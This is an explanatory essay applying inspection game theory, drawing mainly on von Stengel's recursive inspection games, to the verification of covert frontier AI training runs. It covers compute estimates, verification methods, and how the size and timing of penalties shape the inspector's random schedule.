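# Random Inspections and Covert AI Training Runs: Whether a Limited Budget Deters, and Whether the Schedule Can Ignore What a Run Is Worth

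## What a covert training run is, and how it could be inspected

A covert training run is the training of an AI model without an inspector's knowledge, in breach of a rule that forbids the run or requires the developer to declare it. The developer may be a company or a state programme, and the inspector may be a regulator, a treaty body, a rival state or an appointed auditor. The inspector can usually afford only a few inspections and has to choose when to use them, while the developer chooses when to carry out the run. Researchers have studied such problems since the 1960s using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides.

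As of December 2026, general bans on training frontier models (those at or near the most capable level) are still proposals. MIRI's *Summary*, published in 2026 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international agreement, works out how states could check a halt or a limit if they agreed to one. The industry is discussing a milder, voluntary approach. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is the AI company Anthropic's response to a suggestion from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that each lab adopt common limits and promise not to cross one until it can understand and monitor its models well enough.

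However, several governments impose requirements on models whose training runs exceed a stated amount of computation, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. So a developer can already have a reason to understate the size of a run, although a ban would give it a much stronger one.

### What a frontier run uses

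Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition, so the field measures the size of a run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of operations per second. Epoch AI estimates that the largest publicly known run, which trained Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so such records tend to be broken quickly.

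The operations happen on specialised chips. These chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI converts chips by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can do per second at its peak. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so it counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

For a rough estimate, suppose an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, about 40% of its peak in 16-bit arithmetic. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP then takes 14.5 million chip-days, or 100,000 chips working for nearly five months. At around 1,000 watts per chip, Epoch AI's figure, the chips alone would draw 100 megawatts. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of the size, would take 30,000 chips a little over three months and draw 30 megawatts. At the H100's release price of $34,000, those chips would cost about a billion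 dollars. Engineers also have to build the software, prepare the data and keep the machines running, so a fair number of them will know that something is going on.

A developer with fewer chips can't compensate by training indefinitely. Chips and training methods keep improving, so beyond a certain run length the developer would do better to start later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that length at about nine months, with a range from six to fourteen.

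These sizes are less certain than they look. Developers rarely publish them, and outside estimates can be off by as much as a factor of 30, as Hannah Ritchie points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (2026). Where a developer discloses too little about a language model, Epoch AI infers the computation from the model's benchmark scores, which overstates the size of a run if the developer is unusually efficient. One hint that this matters came in December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many of them far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the remark in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

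In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computation, because capable models may need fewer chips than the drafters assumed. A commenter replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. That correction is fair, but the worry remains. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so the 30,000 chips in the example above would be 2% of it.

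### Three ways to break the rule

The developer might carry out an undeclared run in a declared data centre. The inspector knows the building and perhaps how many chips it holds. The developer says the chips are answering customers' queries, but some are training a prohibited model. Most chips that can run a finished model can also train a new one, so the inspector cannot tell from the hardware which they are doing. The inspector also has to look beyond the famous laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

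A run in an undeclared data centre poses a different problem, because the inspector doesn't know where to go. Such a run would need chips that nobody has accounted for, and these exist. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The run wouldn't need a large site, either. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the longer study that MIRI's summary condenses, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that several clusters of around 5,000 chips could share one large run over a network. Six of them would make up the 30,000. This is why they would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret buildings.

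Finally, a developer may declare a run but understate its FLOP, or use data or a training method that the agreement rules out. The inspector then knows where and when the run happens but has the wrong description of it.

This division follows *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which splits the task into checking that declared work was what the developer claimed, that known data centres have no unexplained use, and that no hidden data centres exist. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes only between unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. The finer division is more useful for thinking about inspections, since a visit that would expose a false declaration may not help find a data centre that inspectors don't know about.

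### What an inspector can do, and how often

On a site visit, inspectors count chips, compare their serial numbers with the declared inventory, look for tampering and perhaps install cameras. They can also estimate how much computation a data centre did by metering its electricity, though Wasil and colleagues caution that coarse readings may reveal only large violations. In an audit of stored records, inspectors check the logs of what the chips did and may re-run a sample of the work on machines that both sides trust. They aim to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run. Interviews with staff may also expose a large run, because it involves many people, and their accounts may conflict or one of them may decide to talk.

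The methods depend on one another. Counting chips doesn't reveal what they computed last month, so a site visit will probably catch an undeclared run only if the chips also keep activity logs that the inspectors can read. The methods also differ in how ready they are. Baker and colleagues judge that states could start on interviews and whistleblower programmes with relatively little preparation, while a determined state could probably get around the devices on or beside the chips until more research is done. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. If they are right, inspection in the near term will depend heavily on site visits, and inspectors can make only a limited number of those.

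Inspection capacity is limited for several reasons. Inspectors need to understand both AI software and hardware, and people who do are expensive and in demand. Every visit also brings outsiders close to code, data and finished models that a rival would like to steal, so a developer can reasonably argue for fewer visits whether or not it is hiding anything. Inspections between states also raise concerns about sovereignty, and governments have tended to address these by setting the number of inspections in the treaty. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for 18 on-site inspections a year. Permanent monitoring is possible in principle, and an earlier treaty, START I, allowed it at specific facilities. Inspectors who could permanently monitor every relevant site would have much less of a scheduling problem.

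### Why neither side can be predictable

A stage is one period, such as a month, in which the inspector either inspects or doesn't, and the developer either complies or violates. Each decides without knowing the other's choice, and an inspection during a violation always finds it. This is a game in the technical sense, meaning that it has a set of players, a set of actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions.

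Let the developer gain 1 from a violation that the inspector misses and lose 4 from one that the inspector catches. An inspection costs the inspector 1, whatever it finds. A missed violation costs the inspector 10. (The numbers are invented, and only their rough proportions matter.)

| | Developer complies | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | inspector −1, developer 0 | inspector −1, developer −4 |
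| Inspector does not inspect | inspector 0, developer 0 | inspector −10, developer +1 |

If the inspector is certain to inspect, the developer will comply and the inspection is wasted. An inspector who foresees this will not inspect, but then the developer does better to violate, and the inspector should have inspected after all. In each of the table's four cells, one side would do better by switching, and either side loses if the other can predict its choice.

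The way out is for each side to act at random, with the right odds. A mixed strategy is a rule that gives each action a probability and leaves the choice to chance. Let p be the probability of an inspection. Complying brings the developer 0, and violating brings it, on average,

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 4 = 1 − 5p.

The expected gain from violating is zero when p = 1/5, positive when inspections are rarer, and negative when they are more frequent. Let q be the probability of a violation. The inspector always loses 1 by inspecting and loses 10q on average by not inspecting, so the inspector is indifferent when q = 1/10.

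Those two probabilities form an equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player can do better by changing its own while the other's stays the same. The inspector visits one month in five, and the developer cheats one month in ten. The developer may know the one-in-five figure, but it must not know in advance which months the inspector will visit.

The probability p that the inspector inspects does not depend on the value of the run here. Let r be the reward, the developer's gain from a violation that the inspector misses, and let b be the penalty ratio, the loss from a violation that the inspector catches divided by r. The developer is indifferent when (1 − p)r = pbr. The r cancels because the loss is proportional to the reward, leaving p = 1/(1 + b), which for b = 4 is the 1/5 found above. With a fixed fine, a more valuable run would require more frequent inspection. A single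 month settles little, since a real inspector has several inspections to spread over many months and the developer may be able to count how many are left, but the same issue comes up in the longer game.

When to use the available inspections, how many to buy, and whether they deter the developer are separate questions. The number to buy depends on what each inspection costs and how much harm a missed run would do. Scheduling them well does not guarantee deterrence. In the example, both sides play as well as they can, and the developer still violates a tenth of the time. Raising the developer's penalty from 4 to 9 lets the inspector cut inspections from one month in five to one in ten, but the violation rate stays the same because it depends on the inspector's costs, not on the penalty. To get full compliance, the inspector would have to commit publicly to inspecting slightly more often than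 the equilibrium requires, and then keep doing so even though, with the developer complying, each inspection finds nothing.

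## Theory: the game with a fixed number of inspections

An inspector with several inspections to spread over many months pays for each one in a roundabout way, because it then has one fewer for the months that remain. If the developer sees the visits, it can count them too, and it may simply wait until the inspector has none left. The earliest known analysis of this problem over time is by Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. Melvin Dresher wrote it at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. His inspector may examine a fixed number of items or events within a fixed period, such as products from an assembly line under a limit on military production, or tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. (The nuclear powers were then haggling over how many inspections a test ban should allow.)

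In Dresher's basic game, the inspected party violates at most once. More than fifty years later, von Stengel (2016) solved a version with any number of violations, each with its own reward, in *Recursive Inspection Games*. The two games share most of their rules, which apply to a developer and a covert training run as follows.

The inspector has m inspections left for the remaining n months. The developer wants to commit up to k violations, at most one a month. Von Stengel's example is a series of thefts of nuclear material, in which the theft that completes a bomb is worth far more than the earlier ones. A developer might similarly want to test a method in a few small prohibited runs before the large run it really cares about.

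The developer sees every inspection, so it always knows m. The inspector learns of a violation only by inspecting in the same month, and such an inspection always finds it. The game then ends, and the developer pays a penalty of b times the reward that this violation would have brought, but keeps what it gained from earlier ones. Von Stengel ends the game at detection because an exposed violator would probably face much tighter surveillance. Ferguson and Melolidakis (1998), in *On the Inspection Game*, mainly study games that continue after the violator pays, but they too think that stopping at detection suits arms control better.

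In this game, using an inspection means only that the inspector can't use it later, and inspections left over at the end are worthless. Both assumptions are reasonable for a treaty quota. The assumptions about the violation are less realistic, because a frontier run lasts for months, which gives the inspector more than one chance to find it, but a real inspection can miss a run.

### One month of the game

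Suppose for now that the developer wants only one violation, worth r. Let W(n, m) be its expected gain when n months and m inspections remain. As long as the inspector has some inspections left, but too few for every month, the developer's prospects look like this:

| | Developer complies | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | W(n − 1, m − 1) | −b × r, and the game ends |
| Inspector does not inspect | W(n − 1, m) | +r |

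In the one-month game, complying always gave the developer zero. Here, a developer that complies this month can still violate later, so complying can be worth a good deal. Its value depends on the shorter game that remains, which in turn depends on games that are shorter still. The calculation is therefore a recursion, and it ends at two simple cases. If no inspections are left, the developer can violate safely, so W(n, 0) = r. If there is an inspection for every remaining month, the inspector can inspect every month, so the developer complies and W(n, n) = 0.

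If the developer wants to commit several violations, the bottom right-hand cell becomes the reward for the next violation plus the expected gain from those after it. The rest of the table stays the same, but we must also keep track of how many violations remain.

Von Stengel starts with a zero-sum game, in which the inspector loses exactly what the developer gains. He proves that, as in the one-month game, each side has to randomise at every stage where both have a real choice.

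The recursion assumes that the inspector learns, after each month without a visit, whether a violation took place, but in practice it usually won't. With a single violation, the recursion still holds. Once the developer has got away with the violation, nothing the inspector does matters, so the inspector may as well act as if the violation were still to come. With several violations, the recursion holds only because the penalty is proportional to the reward.

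### Two months and one inspection

The smallest interesting case has two months and a single inspection. Let p be the probability that the inspector uses it in month 1.

If the developer complies in month 1, everything depends on whether the inspector came. If it did, the budget is gone and the developer collects r in month 2. If it didn't, it will come in month 2 and the developer gets nothing. Complying is therefore worth p × r on average. Violating in month 1 brings r with probability 1 − p and costs b × r with probability p. The inspector does best by making the two options equally good:

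p × r = (1 − p) × r − p × b × r.

Dividing by r and collecting the terms in p gives p × (2 + b) = 1, so

p = 1/(2 + b), and the developer's expected gain is p × r = r/(2 + b).

The developer would gain more at any other p, by violating at once if p were lower or by waiting for month 2 if it were higher. If the penalty equals the reward (b = 1), the inspector comes in month 1 with probability 1/3 and the developer's expected gain is r/3. If the penalty is nine times the reward, the probability falls to 1/11 and the expected gain to r/11. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, a monograph that grew out of work on nuclear safeguards, reach the same solution and add that the developer would gain less if it couldn't see the inspection.

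The probability of an inspection in month 1 equals the developer's expected gain (in units of r) because waiting pays off exactly when the inspector has already used the inspection in month 1. For the same reason, the inspector comes in month 1 a little less often than in the one-month game, where p was 1/(1 + b). Inspecting in month 1 with probability 1/(1 + b) would reduce the developer's average gain from a violation that month to zero, but it would leave month 2 open more often than necessary.

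A third month takes one more step. If the inspector comes in month 1, the developer can be sure of r later. If not, the two sides are in the two-month game, which is worth r/(2 + b) to the developer. Setting complying equal to violating, in units of r, gives

p + (1 − p)/(2 + b) = 1 − (1 + b) × p,

and the solution is p = 1/(3 + b), with an expected gain of 2r/(3 + b). For b = 1 the extra month raises the developer's expected gain from a third of r to a half.

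### The general solution

Von Stengel's formulas cover any number of months and inspections. Write C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i months out of n, and define

s(n, m) = C(n, 0) × bᵐ + C(n, 1) × bᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(n, m).

Then, as long as there are fewer inspections than months,

- the probability of an inspection this month is p = s(n − 1, m − 1)/s(n, m);
- the expected gain from a single violation is W(n, m) = r × C(n − 1, m)/s(n, m).

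For two months and one inspection, s(2, 1) = b + 2, and s(1, 0) and C(1, 1) are both 1, so the formulas give 1/(2 + b), the same value found by hand. Dresher had solved the game for a penalty equal to the reward, and Avenhaus and Krieger credit Höpfinger with extending the solution to other penalties in 1971.

Multiplying the monthly probabilities together gives the probability of each complete schedule, meaning each possible choice of m months out of n. This probability is proportional to a weight of (1 + b)ᵏ, where k is the number of consecutive months with inspections at the end of the period. A schedule with no inspection in the final month therefore has weight 1, and one with an inspection in the final month but not in the month before has weight 1 + b. The weights of all the schedules add up to s(n, m). An inspector who draws one schedule at the start, with chances proportional to the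 weights, will inspect with exactly the monthly probabilities in the formula.

So the inspector can reconsider its odds each month but doesn't have to. It needs to know b, but not r or how many violations the developer plans, because neither r nor that number appears in s(n, m).

The tickets also explain the developer's expected gain, which is r times the chance that the inspector has no inspections left for the final month. That chance is C(n − 1, m)/s(n, m), because C(n − 1, m) tickets leave the final month free and each has weight 1. For several violations, von Stengel's formula multiplies the reward for the first by the chance that the final month is free, the reward for the second by the chance that the final two months are free, and so on.

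### Twelve months and three inspections

Consider an inspector with three inspections for a calendar year. Here s(12, 3) = b³ + 12b² + 66b + 220 and s(11, 2) = b² + 11b + 55, while C(11, 3) = 165. For three penalty ratios this gives:

| Penalty ratio b | s(11, 2) | s(12, 3) | Probability of an inspection in January | Expected gain from one violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 220 | 0.250 | 0.750r |
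| 1 | 67 | 299 | 0.224 | 0.552r |
| 9 | 235 | 2,515 | 0.093 | 0.066r |

With b = 0, detection ends the game but the developer incurs no penalty. The inspector therefore chooses its three months at random, with all 220 possible combinations equally likely. Whenever the developer violates, there is a 75% chance that the inspector does not visit that month.

When the fine equals the reward (b = 1), the schedule changes little, and the inspector comes in January slightly less often than one year in four. The fine is a weak deterrent because nine months of the year go without an inspection, and the developer can still expect more than half the value of the run.

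With b = 9 the inspector tends to wait much longer. The 165 tickets with no inspection in December have weight 1 each. Another 45 have an inspection in December but not November, and each has weight 10. Nine have inspections in November and December but not October, each with weight 100, and the single ticket for October, November and December has weight 1,000. The total weight is 2,515. The inspector therefore has a 40% chance (1,000/2,515) of reaching October without having inspected, compared with 3% at b = 1. On average it enters October with 2.2 of its three inspections unused.

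Part of the reason is that a heavy penalty makes even a small chance of inspection enough to deter. Violating now brings the developer r × (1 − (1 + b) × p) on average. At b = 9 this falls to zero when p reaches 10%, so the inspector gains nothing by going above 10% while it still has a choice to make. At that rate it would use an average of only 1.2 inspections a year.

The other inspections are a reserve, which is valuable because using one up without finding anything raises the developer's expected gain. Suppose the developer complies in January. If the inspector visits that month, it has two inspections left for eleven months, and the developer's expected gain nearly triples, from 0.066r to 0.191r. If the inspector stays away, the gain falls to 0.053r. At b = 1, a wasted visit raises the gain only from 0.552r to 0.672r, because it was already high.

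The inspector also doesn't have to use the whole reserve in the autumn. Once it has an inspection left for every remaining month, a 10% chance of a visit each month is enough to make violating unprofitable at b = 9. Many of the inspections would deter the developer without being carried out, provided the developer believes that the inspector could still make them.

The developer randomises too. In the zero-sum game with one violation, it violates in January with probability 1/12 at b = 0, about 7% at b = 1 and 1.4% at b = 9. This apparent benefit of heavy penalties depends on the assumption that the inspector gains from catching a violation.

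### When catching a violation is also a failure

In the zero-sum game, the inspector gains whatever the developer loses, so the inspector's best outcome is to catch a violation. This is an odd assumption for arms control, because a caught violation shows that the agreement failed to prevent one and may well end the agreement. If an inspector found a prohibited training run, the other parties would learn that their rival had been willing to cheat and might start runs of their own.

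Von Stengel therefore adds a version in which both sides dislike a caught violation, an assumption he traces to the mathematician Michael Maschler. The inspector loses r from a missed violation and a × r from a caught one, where a is between 0 and 1 and r only sets the scale of these losses. If there is no violation, both sides get zero.

The inspector's schedule stays the same because, as in the one-month game, it depends only on the developer's payoffs. But how often the developer violates depends on the inspector's payoffs, which have changed.

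Take two months and one inspection again, and let q be the probability that the developer violates in month 1. If the inspector comes in month 1, it loses a × r when there is a violation. When there isn't, it loses r, because the developer will violate safely in month 2. If it stays away, it loses r only when there is a violation in month 1. The inspector is indifferent when

a × q + (1 − q) = q, which gives q = 1/(2 − a).

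This probability lies between one half and one. If a caught violation is half as bad for the inspector as a missed one, the developer violates in month 1 with probability two thirds. The size of the penalty again does not affect this probability.

The result carries over to the year with three inspections. For a = 0.5, the inspector's expected loss is 0.87r, or 87% of the harm from a missed violation, whatever the penalty b. A heavier penalty reduces the developer's expected gain, from 0.552r at b = 1 to 0.066r at b = 9, but the inspector responds by holding back inspections, so its own expected loss stays the same.

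The same puzzle appears in work on ordinary crime. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) cites an argument by Tsebelis that harsher punishment does not change the crime rate. This follows from the model, but it depends on the assumption that the inspector decides afresh each time and skips an inspection whenever it expects compliance.

### Announcing the odds in advance

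An inspector does much better if it can commit to a strategy. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, let the inspector announce its random strategy in advance. The other side can't do the same, because it has already promised to comply and can't openly threaten to break its word. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in their survey *Inspection Games*, call this arrangement leadership and argue that it applies naturally to inspections.

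Maschler's inspector announces essentially the same probabilities as before. Von Stengel describes the inspector as deciding each month whether to inspect by using a roulette wheel or another device whose odds the developer can check. If the inspector visits very slightly more often than those odds require, the developer complies while inspections remain. Once they run out, it violates every month until it has committed all the violations it intended.

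In the two-month game with a = 0.5 and b = 9, the developer violates in month 1 two times out of three if the inspector cannot commit itself. If the inspector can, the developer always complies in month 1 and violates in month 2 only if the inspector has already used its inspection, which happens one time in eleven. Commitment reduces the inspector's expected loss from two thirds of r to one eleventh of r. For the year with three inspections, it reduces the loss from 0.87r to 0.066r, or to 0.552r if b is only 1. A heavy penalty therefore helps the inspector, but only if the inspector can commit itself.

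The developer's expected gain is the same with or without the announcement. It was always indifferent between starting a run and waiting, so its gain must equal what it would get by always waiting. That is r if the budget runs out early and nothing otherwise. If the inspector can commit, the table's figure for three inspections and b = 9 therefore means that the inspector has a 6.6% chance of running out before December, in which case the developer carries out its run without risk. In the other 93.4% of years, the developer complies all year.

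A developer that needs several free months does worse. Suppose it has to complete two small test runs, worth 1 each, before a main run worth 10. The chance that at least the last three months are free is 84/2,515, or 3.3%. The expected gain from the whole plan is about 0.45, compared with 0.66 if the developer could go straight to the main run.

A developer that can wait has an advantage, however, because the game lasts for one year and an agreement on AI might last for many. If the inspector received three new inspections every January and repeated the same lottery, it would have about a 49% chance of running out early at least once in ten years. A run of a given size may be worth less by then, given how fast frontier runs have been growing.

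Keeping the commitment is harder here than in the one-month game, because each fruitless visit also uses up part of the budget. If the developer comes to expect the inspector to skip visits, it will start violating again. To prevent this, the inspector could draw the whole year's ticket in January and deposit it, sealed, with someone both sides trust. This is possible because the schedule doesn't depend on anything the developer does during the year. The seal would prove that the inspector hadn't changed the schedule after the draw, but the developer would still need some assurance that the draw used the right weights.

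### Why no finite penalty is enough

If there are fewer inspections than months, C(n − 1, m) is at least 1 and s(n, m) is finite, so the developer's expected gain is positive for every finite b. Avenhaus and Krieger make the same point about Dresher's game, writing that the inspector has "no deterring strategy".

To make violating unprofitable in every month, the inspector would need at least a 1/(1 + b) chance of inspecting each month, whatever had happened so far. But then it would sometimes inspect in January, February and March, and have no inspections left from April onwards. The developer, having counted the inspections, would know it could violate safely. Raising the penalty makes this sequence less likely but never rules it out.

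How much this matters depends on the size of the penalty and the number of inspections. For twelve months and three inspections, the expected gain falls below 1% of r once the penalty is a little over 21 times the reward. More inspections also reduce the gain. With b = 1, it is 0.552r with three inspections, 0.184r with six, and only r/4,095 with eleven, which most people would call deterrence.

The developer's gain is more worrying at b = 9 with three inspections. It is 0.066r, or about $660 million if a covert run were worth $10 billion to the developer. But a developer can't begin a frontier run as soon as the inspector has used its last visit, because it first needs the chips, the software and a team that keeps quiet. If these preparations cost more than 0.066r, and the developer has to spend that money before it knows whether the inspections will run out, the plan is no longer profitable.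 The model leaves out such costs, and including them would make full deterrence possible with a finite penalty.

Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead fix the overall frequency of inspections, using a public randomising device, rather than their number. At b = 9, an independent chance of slightly more than 10% each month would make violating unprofitable all year round, because a visit in March would not reduce the chance of one in April. The inspector would make about 1.2 visits in an average year, well under the three it has in the example. It would need more than three in only about one year in forty, but the treaty would have to allow the extra visits. At b = 1, the monthly chance would have to exceed one half, which means more than six visits in an average year.

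## Theory: when the schedule can ignore what the run is worth

In von Stengel's solution, the odds of an inspection depend only on the months left (n), the inspections left (m) and the penalty ratio (b), not on how many violations the developer plans or what they are worth.

The developer's strategy and expected gain do depend on these things. With three months, one inspection and a penalty equal to the reward, the inspector comes in month 1 with probability 1/4, whether the developer plans one violation or two. The developer violates in month 1 with probability 1/4 if it plans one violation and 5/12 if it plans two of equal value. Its expected gain rises from 0.5 to 0.75 of a single reward when it plans two.

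The result is narrower than it sounds, because it holds only if the penalty grows in step with the reward.

### An inspector who doesn't know what it has missed

The inspector usually can't tell whether the developer got away with a run in January, but the right inspection odds for February don't depend on that. The inspector can therefore do as well as one who learns about every violation after the fact.

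Dresher nearly found this in 1962. He solved one game in which the inspected party violates at most once and another in which it violates as often as it can, but he computed only the games' values to the players. Von Stengel remarks that if Dresher had also computed the inspection odds, he would probably have noticed that they were the same in both games. Ferguson and Melolidakis call the independence "a very interesting feature".

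For example, suppose the developer plans a small test run worth 1 and then a main run worth 10, again with three months, one inspection and b = 1. Let p be the probability of an inspection in month 1.

- If the developer complies and the inspector comes, both runs are safe afterwards and bring 11. If the inspector stays away, two months and one inspection remain. The developer then has time for only the test run, and its expected gain is 1/3.
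- If the developer violates and the inspector comes, it loses 1. If the inspector stays away, it gains 1 from the test run and expects 10/3 from the main run.

The inspector makes the two choices equally good:

11p + (1 − p)/3 = (1 − p) × (1 + 10/3) − p,

which gives p = 1/4, as before. The main run adds 10p to the value of complying, because an early inspection leaves the way clear for it, and 10(1 − p)/3 to the value of violating. At p = 1/4 both come to 2.5. A main run worth 1,000 would add 250 to each side, and the inspector's odds would still be 1/4.

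The reward also cancels out in the one-month game, which explains part of this result, but not why a large run after a small one should make no difference. Von Stengel looked for an intuitive reason and didn't find one. He tried an argument that the mathematician David Gale devised for games with finite resources. Ferguson and Melolidakis had applied it to a different inspection game, but he couldn't apply it to this one. He concluded that the algebra is the best explanation available. It's therefore hard to guess which changes to the game would preserve the independence, so each one needs its own check.

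### Why the penalty has to be proportional

Von Stengel settled the matter for penalties. He numbers the violations by how many the developer still intends, so the last has reward r₁ and penalty f₁ if caught, the one before it has r₂ and f₂, and so on. His Theorem 2 states that, in zero-sum games where both sides randomise, the inspection odds are the same for every number of remaining violations if and only if the ratios f₁/r₁, f₂/r₂ and so on all equal a common value b.

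The general solution in the previous section implies that equal ratios are sufficient. To show that they are also necessary, von Stengel needs only the last three months of the game, with one inspection left and at least two violations still planned. Suppose that exactly two are planned and that the inspector does not inspect in the first of these months.

Two months and one inspection now remain. If the developer complied, its next violation is the one worth r₂, with penalty f₂. If it violated, it has already collected r₂, and the next violation is the one worth r₁, with penalty f₁. The odds in the two-month game were 1/(2 + b), so the inspector should now come with probability

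1/(2 + f₂/r₂) if the developer complied, or 1/(2 + f₁/r₁) if it violated.

The inspector doesn't know which of these has happened, and a single probability can be right for both only if f₂/r₂ = f₁/r₁. The same argument with three violations left gives f₃/r₃ = f₂/r₂, and so on for any number of violations. The inspector can't ignore this situation, because both sides randomise every month and a longer game therefore always has some chance of reaching it.

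Now suppose the penalty is fixed at 1 for both the test run and the main run, and the main run is worth 10. If the test run hasn't happened, the inspector should come in the second month with probability 1/3. If it has, the penalty is only a tenth of the next reward, and the probability should be 1/2.1, or 48%. The inspector has to compromise between the two. A computer could find the best compromise in a game this small, but only if it were given the value of each run. Maschler asked von Stengel in 1991 whether the solution for a fully informed inspector could help to solve such games, and von Stengel leaves the question open.

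The theorem also assumes that a run is worth the same whenever it happens, which is doubtful for AI because a model of a given size loses value as the frontier advances. Suppose there are two months and one inspection, and a run is worth r in month 1 but only d × r in month 2. Complying in month 1 then has an expected value of p × d × r, and the probability of inspecting in month 1 becomes p = 1/(1 + b + d). At b = 1 and d = 1/2 this is 40%, compared with 33% if the value stays constant. The inspector therefore needs some idea of how fast a run's value falls, even though it doesn't need to know how much the run is worth.

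### What a fixed penalty does

In the example with twelve months and three inspections, suppose the rules set a fixed penalty of 9 for any prohibited run, in the same units as the reward. The table compares this with a penalty of nine times the reward. With that second penalty, the January probability is always 0.093. The inspector knows the reward in every row.

| Reward from the run | Penalty ratio under the fixed penalty | Probability of an inspection in January | Developer's expected gain, fixed penalty | Developer's expected gain, proportional penalty |
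|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.093 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.175 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.224 | 4.97 | 0.59 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 0.247 | 65.5 | 5.9 |

When the reward rises from 1 to 9, the expected gain under the fixed penalty rises about 76-fold, because the run is worth nine times as much and the developer can expect to keep 8.4 times as large a share of its value (165/299 instead of 165/2,515). Under the proportional penalty, the share stays the same, so the gain rises ninefold.

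An inspector with enough inspections can respond to a more valuable run by inspecting more often. In the one-month game with a fine of 9, the probability of an inspection rises from 10% for a reward of 1 to 50% for a reward of 9 and 91% for a reward of 90. An inspector limited to three visits a year can only move them earlier, and the probability of a January visit can never exceed 25%, its value when there is no penalty.

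### What it costs to guess wrong

The inspector in the table adjusted its schedule to the reward, but a real inspector may know little about what a run is worth to the developer. Suppose the inspector publishes a schedule for the wrong penalty ratio, and the developer, who knows the true ratio, exploits the mistake as fully as possible.

Say the true ratio is 1 and the inspector thinks it is 9. It holds back too many visits, and comes in January with a probability of only 0.0934. Violating in January therefore brings

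(1 − 0.0934) × r − 0.0934 × r = 0.813r,

compared with 0.552r under the right schedule. Waiting wouldn't help the developer. If the inspector comes in January, the chance of a visit in February is 0.0809, and otherwise it is 0.0947. Weighted by how likely each case is, these average 0.0934 again. The same is true of later months, and the developer can't lower its average risk by watching the inspector and picking its moment. If it waits too long, it may also find that the inspector has a visit left for every remaining month.

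In the opposite case the true ratio is 9 and the inspector uses the schedule for b = 0, choosing its three months purely at random. A run in January would now bring 0.75r − 0.25 × 9r = −1.5r on average. The developer does better to comply until the third visit and then start its run, since no inspections remain. This fails only if the last visit falls in December. In the other 165 of the 220 possible schedules the developer gets r, so its expected gain is 0.75r instead of 0.066r. Starting earlier wouldn't increase this gain, because while an inspection remains, the chance of a visit is never below 10%, the level at which a run stops being profitable.

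The same two calculations cover other guesses:

| Schedule designed for | Expected gain if the true ratio is 1 | Expected gain if the true ratio is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 0.750r | 0.750r |
| b = 1 | 0.552r | 0.552r |
| b = 9 | 0.813r | 0.066r |
| b = 21 | 0.910r | 0.550r |

If the inspector's guess is too low, the developer gets exactly what it would get if the guess were right, and the extra severity of the penalty is wasted. If the guess is too high, the developer violates at once. Small mistakes matter too. With a true ratio of 9, the developer gains 0.081r if the inspector assumes 8, but 0.140r if the inspector assumes 10.

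An inspector unsure of the ratio should therefore plan for the lowest one it thinks plausible, which under a fixed penalty means the most valuable plausible run. If every penalty is at least b times the reward, the schedule for b limits the developer's gain to the amount given by von Stengel's formula. This holds even for several runs with different ratios, because heavier penalties can't make a developer better off against the same schedule. So the inspector can get a useful guarantee without exact proportionality, as long as it knows a minimum ratio and that minimum is high enough.

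Designing the schedule for a valuable run weakens deterrence of ordinary runs. With a fixed penalty of 9 and a run that may be worth either 1 or 9, the schedule designed for the run worth 9 allows an expected gain of 0.55 from the run worth 1 and 4.97 from the run worth 9. The schedule designed for the run worth 1 allows gains of 0.066 and 7.32, respectively. The first schedule is more sensible if the inspector mainly fears the more valuable run, but it gives up most of the deterrence that the penalty could have provided against the less valuable one.

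### Several sites with different stakes

An inspector usually has to decide where to go as well as when, and the value of a run matters to the choice of where even if penalties are proportional. *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) studies a single round in which an inspector divides a limited amount of effort among sites and a violator chooses where to cheat. The inspector concentrates on the most tempting sites until all the sites it inspects are equally tempting. It ignores any site that would be less tempting than these even without inspection.

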